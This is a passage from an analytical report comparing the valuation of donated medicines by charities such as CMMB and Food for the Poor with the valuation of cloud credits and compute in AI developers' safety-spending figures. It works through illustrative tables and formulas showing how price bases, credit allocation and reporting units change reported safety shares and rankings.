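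A legal restriction differs from a donor's restriction because it would also bind a buyer. PKF O'Connor Davies' *Valuation Considerations When Recording Gifts-in-Kind of Nonfinancial Assets* (2018) gives the example of foreign drugs that US standards keep out of the country, which a charity should value at international prices. Identical drugs could therefore have very different fair values, depending on whether the law or the donor keeps them out of US pharmacies.

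The charities have a fairly strong case on the accounting. The California Attorney General later complained that FASB "allows nonprofits to claim the products' U.S. prices" despite such restrictions. That is hard to reconcile with his office's 2018 claim that using those prices broke the rules. Bob Mims, a former chairman of FASB's advisory committee on nonprofits, also doubted the state's reading of the rules. He told The NonProfit Times that if a pill cost $200 in the United States and a nickel abroad, the right value was probably somewhere in between.

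The state had one argument that could succeed even on the charities' reading. It alleged that CMMB's drugs were usually too close to expiry to sell in the United States. An expiry date applies no matter who buys the drug, so drugs that close to expiry would not have fetched the normal US price.

The auditors' approval is good evidence that the accounts followed the rules, but it doesn't show that the fundraising claims were fair. A donor can't learn from an audit how much of a $100 cash gift will go to overhead. Industry practice is weaker evidence, because every charity that ships drugs looks more efficient when it values them at the higher price. Patrick Moynihan, who runs a charity supporting a school in Haiti, complained that honest charities couldn't match such ratios.

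### How the courts ruled

The administrative law judge found that CMMB and Food for the Poor had followed accounting rules in valuing their drugs, but had deceived donors into believing that nearly all of their money would go to programmes. The judge upheld the penalties against both charities and told them to stop showing California donors a ratio that combined cash with donated goods, but refused to revoke Food for the Poor's registration.

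However, a judge in a California case called it "counterintuitive" to use US prices to value drugs restricted to other countries, according to NASCO (2020), an association of state charity regulators.

The charities then went to court, and in 2021 a trial judge in Los Angeles cancelled the penalties on free-speech grounds. The judge ruled that the state's power to order charities to stop making such statements unconstitutionally restrained speech, and that its ban on deceptive fundraising was too broad. The judge also found that the evidence supported the conclusion that the fundraising was deceptive.

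CMMB announced the first of these rulings as a decision in its favour. It mentioned that the administrative judge had approved its accounting but omitted the judge's finding that its advertised ratio was deceptive.

In March 2025 the Court of Appeal lifted the trial judge's permanent ban on enforcing the two provisions, because the charities had neither asked for a ban in their complaints nor proved that they needed one. It sent the question of a ban back to the trial court. The state had not appealed the constitutional rulings, so the penalties remained cancelled. MAP International had challenged the order against it but was not part of this appeal.

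### New rules on disclosure

While these cases were under way, California's legislature tried to settle which prices charities should use. Under its 2019 bill, if a donor had barred a drug from the United States, the charity would have had to value it at prices in the country where patients would receive it. If the charity couldn't find those prices, it could have made a reasonable estimate.

Accountants objected that charities would need two sets of books, one for California and one for everyone else. The Nonprofit Alliance, a trade association, pointed out that a charity may not know at the end of its financial year which country will receive the drugs in its warehouse. The charity would also have to research wholesale prices in every country it serves. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as too burdensome, although he agreed "that overvaluation is a problem".

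FASB's 2020 amendment instead made charities disclose more about their valuations but left them free to use US prices. According to Wipfli's *Answering FAQs around ASU 2020-07 and contributed nonfinancial assets*, one concern behind the amendment was that charities were using US wholesale prices for drugs they couldn't sell in the United States. The amendment applies to financial years beginning after 15 June 2021, as the Journal of Accountancy notes, so charities that use the calendar year first had to comply in 2022.

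No published study appears to have measured whether the amendment changed the values charities report. Food for the Poor's figures changed sharply at about that time, according to its *Financial Information*.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aid distributed | $790.4 million | $386 million |
| Tractor-trailers of aid | 3,402 | 2,691 |
| Aid per tractor-trailer (calculated) | $232,000 | $143,000 |
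| Programme share of expenses | 94% | 88.2% |
| Fundraising share of expenses | 4.9% | 9.2% |

The value of the aid fell by 51%, but the number of tractor-trailers fell by only 21%. Food for the Poor may have started using lower prices, or it may have shipped fewer medicines and more food. The charity doesn't explain the drop in value, and one charity's figures can't show that the disclosure rule caused it.

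The figures do show how strongly the value of donated goods affects a spending ratio. Food for the Poor attributes the rise in its fundraising share to inflation and stiffer competition for donors. But if the aid it distributed was roughly equal to its programme spending, it spent about $41 million on fundraising in 2021 and $40 million in 2022. In that case, the share nearly doubled because the aid was worth less.

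### Applying this to cloud credits

Like these charities, a developer that gives away cloud or model credits has to choose which market's prices to value them at, although the price gaps are smaller. Google's list price for an hour on its Ironwood chip is about 7.5 times what Anthropic is estimated to pay, while CMMB valued the simvastatin at no less than 185 times the international price.

Restrictions on use also make credits worth less to the recipient than their face value. The drug companies' conditions kept the pills out of an expensive market, whereas cloud credits often tie the recipient to an expensive provider. A laboratory with AWS credits, for example, can't spend them at a cheaper one.

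Credits can raise the share of spending that a developer reports for safety, just as donated drugs raise the share that a charity reports for its programmes. Suppose a developer spends $900 million on research, including $50 million on safety, and gives outside safety researchers $100 million in credits. If it counts the credits at face value, safety is 15% of the $1 billion total. At 15 cents on the dollar, the share is 7%, and without the credits it is under 6%.

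The administrative judge's remedy would work here too. If a developer reported cash and credits separately, its cash figure wouldn't depend on how the credits were priced.

Credits are harder to value than medicines in one respect. Anyone could look up the world price of a deworming pill, but credits usually have no market price because recipients can rarely resell them. An appraiser has to start from the price of the compute and estimate how much the restrictions on the credit lower its value.

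Donated drugs and cloud credits both expire, but a drug company has already paid to make a pill that expires in a warehouse, whereas a cloud provider avoids most of the cost of supplying the compute if nobody uses the credit.

Cloud providers also often expect something in return. Drug companies had commercial interests too, since their restrictions protected their US sales, but they didn't take shares in the charities. When a cloud provider takes shares in a developer in return for credits, counting the credits' full value as a gift overstates what the provider gave away.

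## One safety programme at several prices, and the effect on comparisons

A charity that values its pills at a higher price reports more programme spending, both in dollars and as a share of its budget. For an AI developer, a higher price per GPU-hour raises safety spending in dollars but can lower its share of the budget, because the price applies to all of the developer's research and not only to the safety part.

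A hypothetical developer uses 100 million GPU-hours for research in a year, 5 million of them for safety. It also pays $500 million in research wages, including $60 million to safety staff. Its research budget consists only of compute and wages. These figures and the prices in the table are illustrative, but real price lists and contracts differ by at least as much as these prices do.

| Price basis | Price per hour | Safety compute | Safety compute and wages | Research budget | Safety share |
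| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List price | $4.00 | $20m | $80m | $900m | 8.9% |
| Market price | $2.50 | $12.5m | $72.5m | $750m | 9.7% |
| Contract price | $1.20 | $6m | $66m | $620m | 10.6% |
| Owner's cost | $0.80 | $4m | $64m | $580m | 11.0% |
| Credits booked at zero | $0 | $0 | $60m | $500m | 12.0% |

The safety team has the same staff and runs the same experiments in every row. Its compute costs five times as much at list price as at owner's cost, but safety's share of the budget is lower at list price. The developer could truthfully announce $20 million of safety compute in one document and an 11% share in another.

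### Why a lower price can raise the safety share

Let *p* be the price of an hour, *H* the total hours and *W* the total wages, and let *H*ₛ and *W*ₛ be the safety parts of each. Then:

Safety share = (*pH*ₛ + *W*ₛ) ÷ (*pH* + *W*)

To find which way the share moves, write *c* for safety's part of compute (*H*ₛ ÷ *H*, or 5%) and *w* for its part of wages (*W*ₛ ÷ *W*, or 12%). Write *k* for compute's part of the whole budget, *pH* ÷ (*pH* + *W*). Since *pH*ₛ is *c* times *pH*, and *W*ₛ is *w* times *W*, the formula becomes:

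Safety share = *kc* + (1 − *k*)*w*

The share is therefore an average of 5% and 12%, weighted by how much of the budget goes to compute. A lower compute price reduces *k* because wages stay the same, and a smaller *k* moves the average towards *w*. So a lower price raises the safety share exactly when safety's part of wages (*w*) exceeds its part of compute (*c*). If the two are equal, the price makes no difference.

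Differentiating the share with respect to price gives the same answer. The slope is (*H*ₛ*W* − *HW*ₛ) ÷ (*pH* + *W*)², which is negative exactly when *w* exceeds *c*. In the example, the share falls by about 0.4 percentage points per extra dollar at a price of $4 and by about 0.9 points at $1.20.

The effect reverses for a safety team that uses a lot of compute relative to its staff. If the team used 20 million hours with the same $60 million of wages, safety would be 15.6% of the budget at $4 an hour, 13.5% at $1.20 and 12% at zero. This developer's safety spending would look highest at list price, both in dollars and as a percentage of the budget.

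If every team's hours are priced the same, the first developer's share must be between 5% and 12%. Pricing the safety team's hours at $4 and everyone else's at $1.20 would raise it to 12.6%.

These differences can decide whether a developer meets a target. If a rule required at least 10% of the research budget to go to safety, far below the one-third that some researchers have proposed, the first developer would comply only at prices of $2 an hour or less.

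The price assigned to compute affects the safety share less when compute dominates the budget. Kahn's figures suggest that compute was roughly 60% of Anthropic's research costs in the first half of 2026. If a developer spent 60% of its budget on compute at $1.20 an hour, and safety again had 5% of compute and 12% of wages, the safety share would be 7.8%. At $4 an hour it would be 6.2%. If compute were 90% of the budget at $1.20, the safety share would be 5.7% at that price and 5.2% at $4. Booking the credits at zero would give 12% in both cases, because only wages would be left.

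The quantity *k* is a proposed public measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track compute's share of research and development spending, since a rising share could mean that AI is taking over work from people. They warn that a change in compute prices could also change the share. In the example, *k* is 44% at list price and 19% at contract price, so the choice of price could make the same laboratory look more than twice as automated.

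### How prices can reverse a ranking

Suppose developer A, the one in the table, reports its 5 million safety hours at its contract price of $1.20 an hour, for a total of $6 million. Developer B uses 3 million hours on identical chips and reports them at the $4 list price, for a total of $12 million. B's reported spending on safety compute is twice A's, even though B uses 40% fewer chip hours.

A uses 1.67 times as many hours as B, so B's total will be higher than A's whenever B pays more than 1.67 times as much per hour. Prices can differ by much more than that. For example, the list price in Microsoft's internal emails was 4.8 times what OpenAI paid.

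The ranking would be wrong as a measure of research even if B were a small company that actually paid $4 an hour. B would then have spent more money on safety compute, which might reflect its priorities. But A would still have run more machines for longer, so a reader who used the ranking to judge how many experiments the money bought would put the two companies in the wrong order.

Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Suppose B has the same staff, wages and total hours as A but uses 6 million hours for safety, 20% more than A. Safety is then 9.3% of B's research budget at $4 an hour, compared with 10.6% of A's at $1.20. B does more safety research with the same resources, but its higher hourly price makes its safety spending look larger in dollars and smaller as a percentage.

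### When credits cover only some of the hours

Developers often pay for part of their compute with credits and the rest with cash, so the cost of the safety programme depends on which compute hours the developer treats as free.

Suppose developer A has credits for 40 million of its 100 million hours, at the contract price of $1.20 an hour. It uses $48 million of credits and pays $72 million in cash. With wages, its cash budget is $572 million.

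| Hours that A treats as free | Cash cost of safety compute | Safety share of cash spent on compute | Safety share of cash budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety hours first | $0 | 0% | 10.5% |
| 40% of every team's hours | $3.6m | 5% | 11.1% |
| Other teams' hours first | $6m | 8.3% | 11.5% |

A's total cash bill is $72 million in every row. The company spends the same amount on research each time and only moves the credits from one team's account to another's.

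Standard cloud billing rules make this choice easy. According to AWS, a credit shared across an organisation's accounts first covers the account that owns it, then goes to the account with the highest spending. If the safety team's account owned A's credits, they would cover its entire $6 million bill before anyone else benefited. If a head-office account with no usage owned them, they would all go to the largest user, perhaps the team training the next model, and the safety team would pay in full.

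Customers can also override these defaults with controls that AWS introduced in June 2026, which let them restrict a credit to chosen accounts or pause it. AWS had good reasons for adding the controls, such as helping universities keep grant-funded credits within approved projects, but a developer could also use them to make its safety research look more or less expensive. AWS calculates each bill from the sharing preference in force on the last day of the month, so the developer could change the preference after the researchers had finished the month's work.

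These are the rules for ordinary AWS customers. A developer with a contract worth billions may have negotiated different ones, and no public document describes how Anthropic or OpenAI allocates credits among its teams.

Dividing the credits in proportion to hours is usually the most defensible method. It gives every team the same average cash price ($0.72 an hour in the example), so safety's share of compute spending equals its share of hours. But if the provider gives a credit only for safety research, it makes sense to deduct it from the safety team's bill alone, because the other teams could never have used it.

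### A new price with no new work

A developer's safety figure can also change from one year to the next because its supplier charges more. Suppose A renews its contract and the price rises from $1.20 to $1.80, while its staff, wages and hours all stay the same. Its safety compute now costs $9 million instead of $6 million. A could truthfully announce a 50% increase in spending on safety compute, while a critic could correctly report a decline in safety's share of its research budget, from 10.6% to 10.1%.

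A price rise can also hide a cut. If A reduced its safety hours from 5 million to 4 million in the year of the new contract, it would still report 20% more spending, $7.2 million instead of $6 million. Splitting the change into two parts reveals the cut:

- Fewer hours at the old price: −1 million × $1.20 = −$1.2 million
- A higher price for the remaining hours: 4 million × $0.60 = +$2.4 million

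Statisticians use a similar method to separate growth in output from inflation. It requires either the hours or the price for both years, and a developer that publishes only dollar totals provides neither.

A developer that owns its machines has the same problem when it changes the assumed life of its chips. If a longer life reduced the owner's cost from $0.80 to $0.70 an hour, the safety team's 5 million hours would cost $3.5 million instead of $4 million.

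### Hours and chip speed

The most direct remedy is to report hours. The table shows how this and other remedies affect the figures for A and B, assuming that B uses 40 million hours for all its research and has a contract price of $2.

| Reporting unit | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dollars, each at the price it chose | $6m | $12m |
| GPU-hours | 5m | 3m |
| Speed-adjusted hours, identical chips | 5m | 3m |
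| Speed-adjusted hours, if B's chips are twice as fast | 5m | 6m |
| Share of research compute | 5% | 7.5% |
| Dollars at a common price of $2.50 | $12.5m | $7.5m |
| Dollars, both at list price | $20m | $12m |
| Dollars, both at contract price | $6m | $6m |

Comparing hours removes the effect of discounts, credits and price changes, and it restores the correct order if A and B use identical chips. It fails when the chips differ, because a safety team that moved its experiments to machines half as fast would report twice as many hours for the same work.

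Adjusting for speed fixes this. Suppose half of A's 100 million hours are on H100s and half are on a newer chip that is twice as fast. The safety team uses 4 million hours on H100s and 1 million on the newer chip. In H100-equivalents, it uses 6 million hours out of 150 million, so its share of compute is 4% rather than the 5% that raw hours give.

But "twice as fast" depends on the precision of the numbers the chip is working with, because a new chip may improve more at one precision than at another. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) defines an H100-equivalent by a chip's speed with 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses peak speed with 8-bit numbers. If A's newer chip is twice as fast as an H100 at 16 bits but three times as fast at 8 bits, switching from the 16-bit to the 8-bit definition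 raises the safety total from 6 million to 7 million H100-equivalent hours and lowers the safety share from 4% to 3.5%.

Measured growth can also depend on the physical unit used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a little under tenfold. The estimated growth in H100-equivalents was higher, at about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation with the same power.

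Chips also run below their peak speed. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, which reached 38–43% of the theoretical peak on H100s, and attributes such shortfalls to memory, networks and software. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers on language processing, counted the chips that researchers said they used, but notes that the same set of chips could have been used for a short test or a long training run. In a manual check of 240 papers that named their chips, only 92 indicated how much the researchers had used them.

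One could instead count floating-point operations (FLOP). This would exclude idle time, but it could make safety research look smaller. Suppose A's safety experiments are small and irregular and run at 20% of peak speed, while the rest of its research runs at 40%. If all the chips are identical, safety would account for 5% of the hours but only 2.6% of the operations. A would still have given the safety team 5% of its machines, which its other teams could not use.

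FLOP counts also have their own conventions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind its database of AI models, makes no adjustment for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Researchers still disagree about how well FLOP predict training time and energy, according to *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026). For safety compute, speed-adjusted hours seem better, as long as the developer publishes its conversion ratios.

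### Share of total compute

A share of compute, like the one in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, needs no price. It also lets a developer keep its total capacity secret.

The drawback of using a share is that it doesn't show how much research it represents. B's 7.5% is higher than A's 5%, but B's safety team has fewer hours. Among real developers the difference could be much larger. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 615,000 for SpaceX's AI business. If both had devoted 5% of their compute to safety, OpenAI's safety teams would have had about 87,000 H100-equivalents and SpaceX's about 31,000.

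Outsiders can multiply the share of compute a developer says it spends on safety by an estimate of its computing capacity, but the result may be too uncertain to rank developers of similar size. If the share were 5% at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Epoch AI's 90% intervals for their capacity would put OpenAI's safety compute between 63,000 and 109,000 H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind's between 50,000 and 127,000.

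The meaning of a share also depends on what "total compute" includes. In Gan's reference case, a developer devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Safety is 5% of all compute but 9.1% of research compute. If the developer's sales grow quickly, safety's share of all compute could fall while its share of research compute stays the same. If total compute doubles in six months, as Gan assumes, the developer must double the safety team's compute to keep its share at 5%.

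A reader can sometimes work out safety's share of compute from budget figures. If a developer publishes safety's share of its research budget (*S*), safety's share of wages (*w*) and compute's share of the budget (*k*), then safety's share of compute is *w* − (*w* − *S*) ÷ *k*. In the example, the list-price figures give 12% − (12% − 8.9%) ÷ 44%, which is 5%, and the contract-price figures give the same result. This works with any price, as long as the developer uses the same one for every team and doesn't round the figures too much.

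### One common price for every developer

A regulator or research group could value every developer's hours at the same price. At $2.50 an hour, A's safety compute comes to $12.5 million and B's to $7.5 million, so the order is right again. If the price also stays fixed from year to year, A's new contract doesn't change its figure.

With a single price for all chips, the dollar figures contain no more information than the hours, but one can add them to wages. Separate prices for each type of chip would also adjust for speed, based on what customers pay for a faster chip rather than its peak arithmetic speed. At November's median on-demand prices, a B200-hour would count as roughly two H100-hours. But there is little basis for pricing chips that only one company rents out, such as Amazon's Trainium.

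Using a common price doesn't determine every ranking. Suppose developer C has the same total hours and wages as A, but uses 7.5 million of those hours and $55 million of those wages for safety.

| Common price per hour | A's safety share | C's safety share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4.00 | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| $2.00 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| $1.20 | 10.6% | 10.3% |

C ranks first if the common price is above $2, and A ranks first if it is below. C uses more machines and A employs more people, so the price determines how many machines count as equal to one researcher, and whoever sets it partly decides the ranking. Reporting machine hours and wages separately would avoid this problem but wouldn't produce a single ranking.

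A common price also doesn't show what each developer gave up. If A gets its hours almost free and B pays the full market price, B spends much more money per hour on its safety programme than A does.

### Dollars with the basis stated

Developers could keep reporting dollars and name the kind of price they used, as OpenAI does when it values its researchers' AI use at list price. If A and B had done this, readers would have known that A's $6 million and B's $12 million weren't comparable. But readers couldn't have adjusted for the difference unless both companies also gave a figure on the same basis.

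FOCUS, an open standard for cloud bills under the Linux Foundation, provides a model for this. Its *Cost Comparison* describes four figures for each charge. List cost and contracted cost correspond to the list and contract prices. Billed cost is the amount invoiced for the period, and effective cost assigns the expense to the period when the customer used the service.

If A prepaid $120 million in January for the whole year, the 5 million safety hours would have a list cost of $20 million, and contracted and effective costs of $6 million each. Their billed cost would be zero, because A would have been billed for the full year in January. FOCUS's *Effective Cost* includes rules to prevent companies from counting a prepayment both when they buy it and when they use it. Credits have their own category, so a safety team's usage could appear at its normal cost, with the credit on a separate line.

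The standard covers prices on a bill, so it leaves out the market price and the owner's cost. It also can't capture shares, notes or warrants that the developer and its supplier exchanged under another agreement. On a contract basis, A and B both spend $6 million, although A gets two-thirds more hours.

Secrecy is probably the main obstacle to publishing contract costs. If a developer published its safety hours along with their contract cost, readers could work out its contract price, since $6 million divided by 5 million hours is $1.20 an hour. With the list cost, readers could also work out the 70% discount, which few suppliers would want other customers to know. Hours and a list-price figure would be much easier to publish, and an auditor could check the contract cost in private.

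### Proposals to report compute in physical units

Dean and Larsen's proposal comes closest to what a comparison of safety programmes would need, because it measures compute in H100-equivalents and separates safety from capabilities. Other proposals mostly concern training runs or research as a whole.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track how they distribute compute, in FLOP, among activities such as pre-training, evaluation, experiments and serving customers. They expect this to be fairly feasible because companies already monitor their compute closely to control costs. But safety isn't a separate category, and safety research could fall under several of the others. They also warn that companies may categorise their work differently and that the data is highly sensitive. They suggest, among other things, that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish totals for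 the industry. If governments asked for safety compute separately, these totals could show whether it was growing overall, but not how developers compared.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Its criteria include the compute for a model's final training run, the compute for the whole project including experiments, the allocation of compute among teams, and the cost of building the model, so a company that met every criterion would publish both physical units and dollars. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the index had changed its criteria and added companies. Training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

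Even developers that release their models for others to download rarely publish complete figures. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied some of the index's criteria to 41 such releases or groups of releases, and only two met the standard for the compute used in the final training run. Some of the others gave GPU-hours but didn't explain their method or say which stage of training the hours covered. Disclosure can also lapse. The developers of OLMo, an unusually open family of models, met the standard for OLMo 2 but not for OLMo 3.

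The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for clear standards for measuring and reporting training compute. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that companies disclose a training run's expected FLOP before it starts, either publicly or only to trusted partners such as governments. Neither proposal would cover most safety research, because it takes place outside the main training run.

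Cloud providers could help check a developer's hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which a provider estimates how much compute a customer has used on its machines. For a developer that rents from several clouds, an auditor would have to add up the providers' figures and include any machines the developer owns. The auditor could then confirm A's 100 million hours, but would also need the developer's records of what its researchers ran to confirm the 5 million for safety.
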